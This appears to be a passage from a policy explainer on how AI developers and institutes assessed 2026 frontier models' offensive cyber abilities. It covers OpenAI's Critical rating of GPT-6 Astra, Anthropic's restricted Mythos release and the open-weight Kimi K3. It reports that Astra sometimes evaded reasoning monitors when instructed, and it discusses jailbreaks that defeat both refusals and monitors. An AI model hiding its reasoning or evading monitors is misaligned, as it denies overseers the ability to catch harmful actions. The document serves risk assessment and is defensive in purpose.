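Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that the test provides no evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. But according to Help Net Security, he also considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks without human help.

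The two judgements are compatible because company networks vary so much. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and he bases his warning on the security practices that the centre commonly sees. Suppose 100,000 companies have networks worth attacking and 3 per cent of those networks are weak enough for a model to take over alone. Then 3,000 companies would be vulnerable, even if every well-defended company could withstand the attack.

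Haigh also thinks models that anyone can download will probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they are four to six months behind the best models. A developer can't monitor or ban the users of a downloadable model. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

The centre advises organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to keep track of the rest and who owns them. They should fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. To limit what an intruder can do, they should protect administrators' accounts, use passkeys where possible, watch continuously for break-ins, and practise isolating and restoring machines. Haigh acknowledges that this advice is not new, only more urgent. A company that takes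 38 days to install a patch would still have to rebuild its whole process to do it within hours.

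## Deciding the risk level and what must follow

An assessor eventually has to stop testing and choose a risk level, usually before the evidence covers every part of the threshold. OpenAI did this publicly in the summer of 2026, when it took less than four weeks to go from suspecting that GPT-6 Astra belonged in Critical, its top cyber tier, to confirming it and releasing the model.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

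On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, lists its first precautions. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began strengthening protection of the model's weights (its parameters), and monitored every use in which Astra acted as an agent. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

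OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter than this as written. Development of a Critical model must halt until the company has specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, and some work continued under tighter controls. Read literally, the rule applies only to a model that has reached the Critical tier, and OpenAI's safeguards were nearly ready for release when it classified Astra as Critical. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI deliberately delayed the classification. But a company with such a rule could avoid halting by finishing its safeguards before its assessment.

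In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds.

### The evidence against the wording

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, one about zero-days and one about novel attacks. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but its summary of the finding closely follows the zero-day condition. The table compares that condition with the evidence available in September.

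| Wording | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "Functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for a browser, an operating system, a database and a phone | Yes |
| "All severity levels" | From an app that could alter text messages without permission to commands run on a computer through its browser | Probably |
| "Many" | Two hardened targets described; dozens of others with weaker or unstated protection | Not shown |
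| "Hardened" | The browser's official release and a hardened set-up of the operating system | Yes, for those two |
| "Critical systems" | Software that very many organisations use, but no power station or bank | Depends on the definition |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts supervised but gave no ideas | Very nearly |

OpenAI's system card rules out most of the human guidance that its summary left possible. The experts could step in only for safety and to check results, and could not share knowledge or suggest where to look. Astra received a goal, the source code, and ordinary research tools. The one substantial exception came when the experts noticed that the first browser build lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release. A criminal could make the same request without any special skill.

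"Many" is much harder to justify. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's challenges and beat ten targets in Sandbox Bench, so it can clearly attack a wide range of software. It also broke two hardened targets, but those were in other tests. OpenAI has not published a count of the hardened systems Astra can break.

The evidence for the novel-attack condition was weak in September. Astra had completed nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, but Irregular does not describe the targets in those scenarios as hardened. The browser exploit began when the browser opened a prepared file, so it did not include getting a victim to open one. AISI's results on its Zero Energy network, published three months later, are much better evidence, even though Astra had a head start and faced no human defenders.

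### Proof or precaution?

Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. Expert help is unlikely to explain this, because OpenAI's experts gave so little. The resources available to Astra may have differed. OpenAI ran it at its highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept its test environments off the public internet.

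One success is also stronger evidence about a model's ability than several failures. Once Astra has escaped the sandbox of an official browser release, failures on other targets can show only that the ability may not extend to many targets. Irregular's evidence for even that is limited, because its suite has only seven challenges rated Elite. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent on such challenges would fail all seven about 3 per cent of the time. Irregular itself concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

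The August decision was therefore a precaution. The September finding rests partly on proof, since OpenAI has shown that Astra can break at least two hardened targets almost unaided. Going from two to "many" is a judgement, which the framework allows because it requires a decision based on all the available evidence. A stricter reader could have left Astra in the High tier, but that would have been the more dangerous mistake. Wrongly rating a model High could put one that can break browsers on sale with safeguards designed for a weaker model, while wrongly rating it Critical causes some weeks of delay and annoys customers.

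### Mythos Preview and a limit that no policy required

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April and chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy had no cyber threshold that could trigger a restriction. In the same document, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy does cover remained low.

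Anthropic limited access to give defenders a chance to repair important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could benefit first if developers released the models carelessly.

The decision was probably good, but it depended on Anthropic's discretion. No rule in the policy required the limit, so none determined when Anthropic could lift it. With a later model, Anthropic restricted the dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk cyber work, and gave a few trusted partners the same model without those safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

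A model's risk tier alone isn't enough to predict how a company will release it. OpenAI put Astra in its highest cyber tier but released it broadly with restrictions, while Anthropic had no cyber tier in its main policy but withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

### Kimi K3 and models that nobody can recall

Anthropic and OpenAI could change their minds because they kept control of their models' weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026. A few days before the planned release, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

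| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed no exploits, so its score came entirely from partial progress. But it finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

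On these results, Kimi K3 was much less dangerous than Mythos Preview. But TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. The licence won't deter criminals, who can remove the model's safeguards by retraining it on their own computers. The developer of a closed model can block a new jailbreak, ban an account or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall copies of released weights.

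An assessor of an open-weight model can't count on safeguards to reduce the risk, so they must assess the model at its most capable, including whatever retraining and better harnesses might add later. OpenAI's framework suggests retraining a model as part of its capability tests if the company plans to publish the weights.

Open-weight models also affect decisions about closed models, because they limit how long restricting a closed model can keep an ability away from attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, uses a similar figure of four to six months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber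 tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

If the same gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement seen in Mythos Preview. When open models do catch up, their price may matter as much as their ability. A full-length network run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

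### What must follow a tier

For a closed model, a higher tier should change what the developer does. OpenAI's measures for Astra are a useful example because each has a weakness an assessor can look for.

| Measure | What OpenAI does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Trains Astra to refuse, and uses separate models to detect and block harmful answers | Somebody finds a jailbreak that works on both |
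| Vetted access | Gives approved defenders fewer restrictions | A thief takes over an approved account |
| Security of the weights | Encrypts them, limits who can reach them and restricts traffic leaving its systems | An insider or intruder copies them |
| Monitoring | Checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour | The alarm comes too late, or Astra hides its reasoning |
| Limits on internal use | Requires a test of Astra's behaviour and a period of restricted use before wider access | The test misses a rare behaviour |

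Developers offer vetted access, checking users before giving them riskier abilities, because defenders also need exploits. In OpenAI's programme, organisations apply for their teams, while individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. Astra's completion rate for authorised practice attacks rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent with the vetted setting, Daybreak Blue. The permissions are still limited. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra with this setting fully completed only 3.5 per cent.

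Securing the weights protects all the other measures, because a stolen copy of Astra would be as hard to control as an open-weight model.

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power and can fail to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor internal research at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the monitored work. In the public product, the monitor runs alongside Astra, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These findings weaken the case for relying on monitoring, even though Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in ordinary tests.

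Limits on internal use matter because a developer's own agents use a model before any customer does. The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's research systems. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely.

These measures also inconvenience innocent users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. An interruption could harm a company trying to contain a break-in, so an assessor should ask for the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of missed attacks.

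### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. To argue that it is acceptable, staff following OpenAI's framework list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to the safeguards that should prevent it, show how well those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. For Astra, OpenAI considered a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

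The Larch scenario shows where such an argument could go wrong. With Heron unrestricted, criminals make 40,000 attempts a year and cause €500 million of damage. Suppose refusals stop 90 per cent of the attempts, and a monitor stops 90 per cent of those that get through.

| | Attempts that get through | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 40,000 | €500 million |
| Refusals only | 4,000 | €50 million |
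| Refusals and monitor, failing independently | 400 | €5 million |
| Refusals and monitor, fooled by the same jailbreaks | 4,000 | €50 million |

Both safeguards work equally well in the last two rows, but the damage differs tenfold. A developer that multiplies two failure rates therefore needs evidence that the safeguards don't fail together. Testers can get this evidence by attacking the whole system and counting how often a prompt that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitor. The developer should also repeat the calculation with its best safeguard removed. If the result is unacceptable, the developer should state that the case for release depends on that one safeguard.

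The argument also needs separate evidence on capability and safeguards. If Heron produces no exploits because it lacks the skill, a jailbreak found after release will change little, but if only its safeguards stopped it, one could give users access to its full capability. OpenAI's staff therefore write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards.

Anthropic may assess in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already put the necessary protections in place. This saves effort, but the safety argument then depends almost entirely on those protections.

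In its public account of Astra, OpenAI describes its safeguards and test results, and concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The full safeguards report is private because parts of it could help attackers. Readers can check much of the evidence for the Critical finding, but less of the evidence on whether release was safe.

The accepted level of risk can also depend on what other developers release. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own. OpenAI must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. An open-weight model as capable as Astra could raise the question of whether OpenAI may relax its safeguards.

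### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews both reports, consists of company leaders. They therefore work for the company that wants to sell the model they are judging. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Fortune (2026) accordingly describes the framework as an internal policy.

Outsiders have accused companies of applying their own rules too leniently. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments with a coding model in February, which OpenAI disputes. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy.

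The Critical finding is some evidence against bias, since it brought OpenAI delays and extra costs. But a company gains more by being generous about its safeguards than about its model's weaknesses, so the decision that the safeguards were sufficient most needs outside checking.

Developers can reply that outsiders do test their models. For example, Irregular published a conclusion that is in tension with OpenAI's. The four companies that tried to jailbreak Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. This helped them look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could. The UK and US institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights were released.

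Outside testing is a good answer to the charge that companies invent their results, but only a partial answer to the charge that they judge themselves. OpenAI promises outside capability tests only when it considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible". Its testers supplied evidence about Astra, but OpenAI decided what that evidence meant and whether to release the model. Outside checking would be stronger if an independent group could see the private safeguards report and publish its own view of the remaining risk, even when it disagreed with the developer.

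### Ten questions for any published cyber assessment

1. **Which version did the testers use?** A score from a model with its filters on may mostly count refusals.
2. **What did they give it?** A model that starts with a patch or a crashing input has less work to do than one that has to find the flaw.
3. **What counted as success?** Look for the number of complete exploits, not just an average that includes partial progress.
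4. **How strong was the target?** Check which defences were on, and whether any defenders could respond.
5. **Was the score still rising when the budget ran out?** If so, a better-funded attacker could probably do more.
6. **How many different targets did the model face?** A hundred runs on one network reveal little about the next network.
7. **Did anyone read the records?** The model may have remembered a published exploit or found an unprotected answer.
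8. **Which words of the threshold lack evidence?** For Astra, the main one was "many".
9. **What happens if the best safeguard fails?** The answer should come from people who tried repeatedly to break it, and should cover stolen weights as well as jailbreaks.
10. **Who outside the company could disagree in public, and when will somebody repeat the assessment?** A better harness or a new open-weight model can make a sound decision out of date within months.
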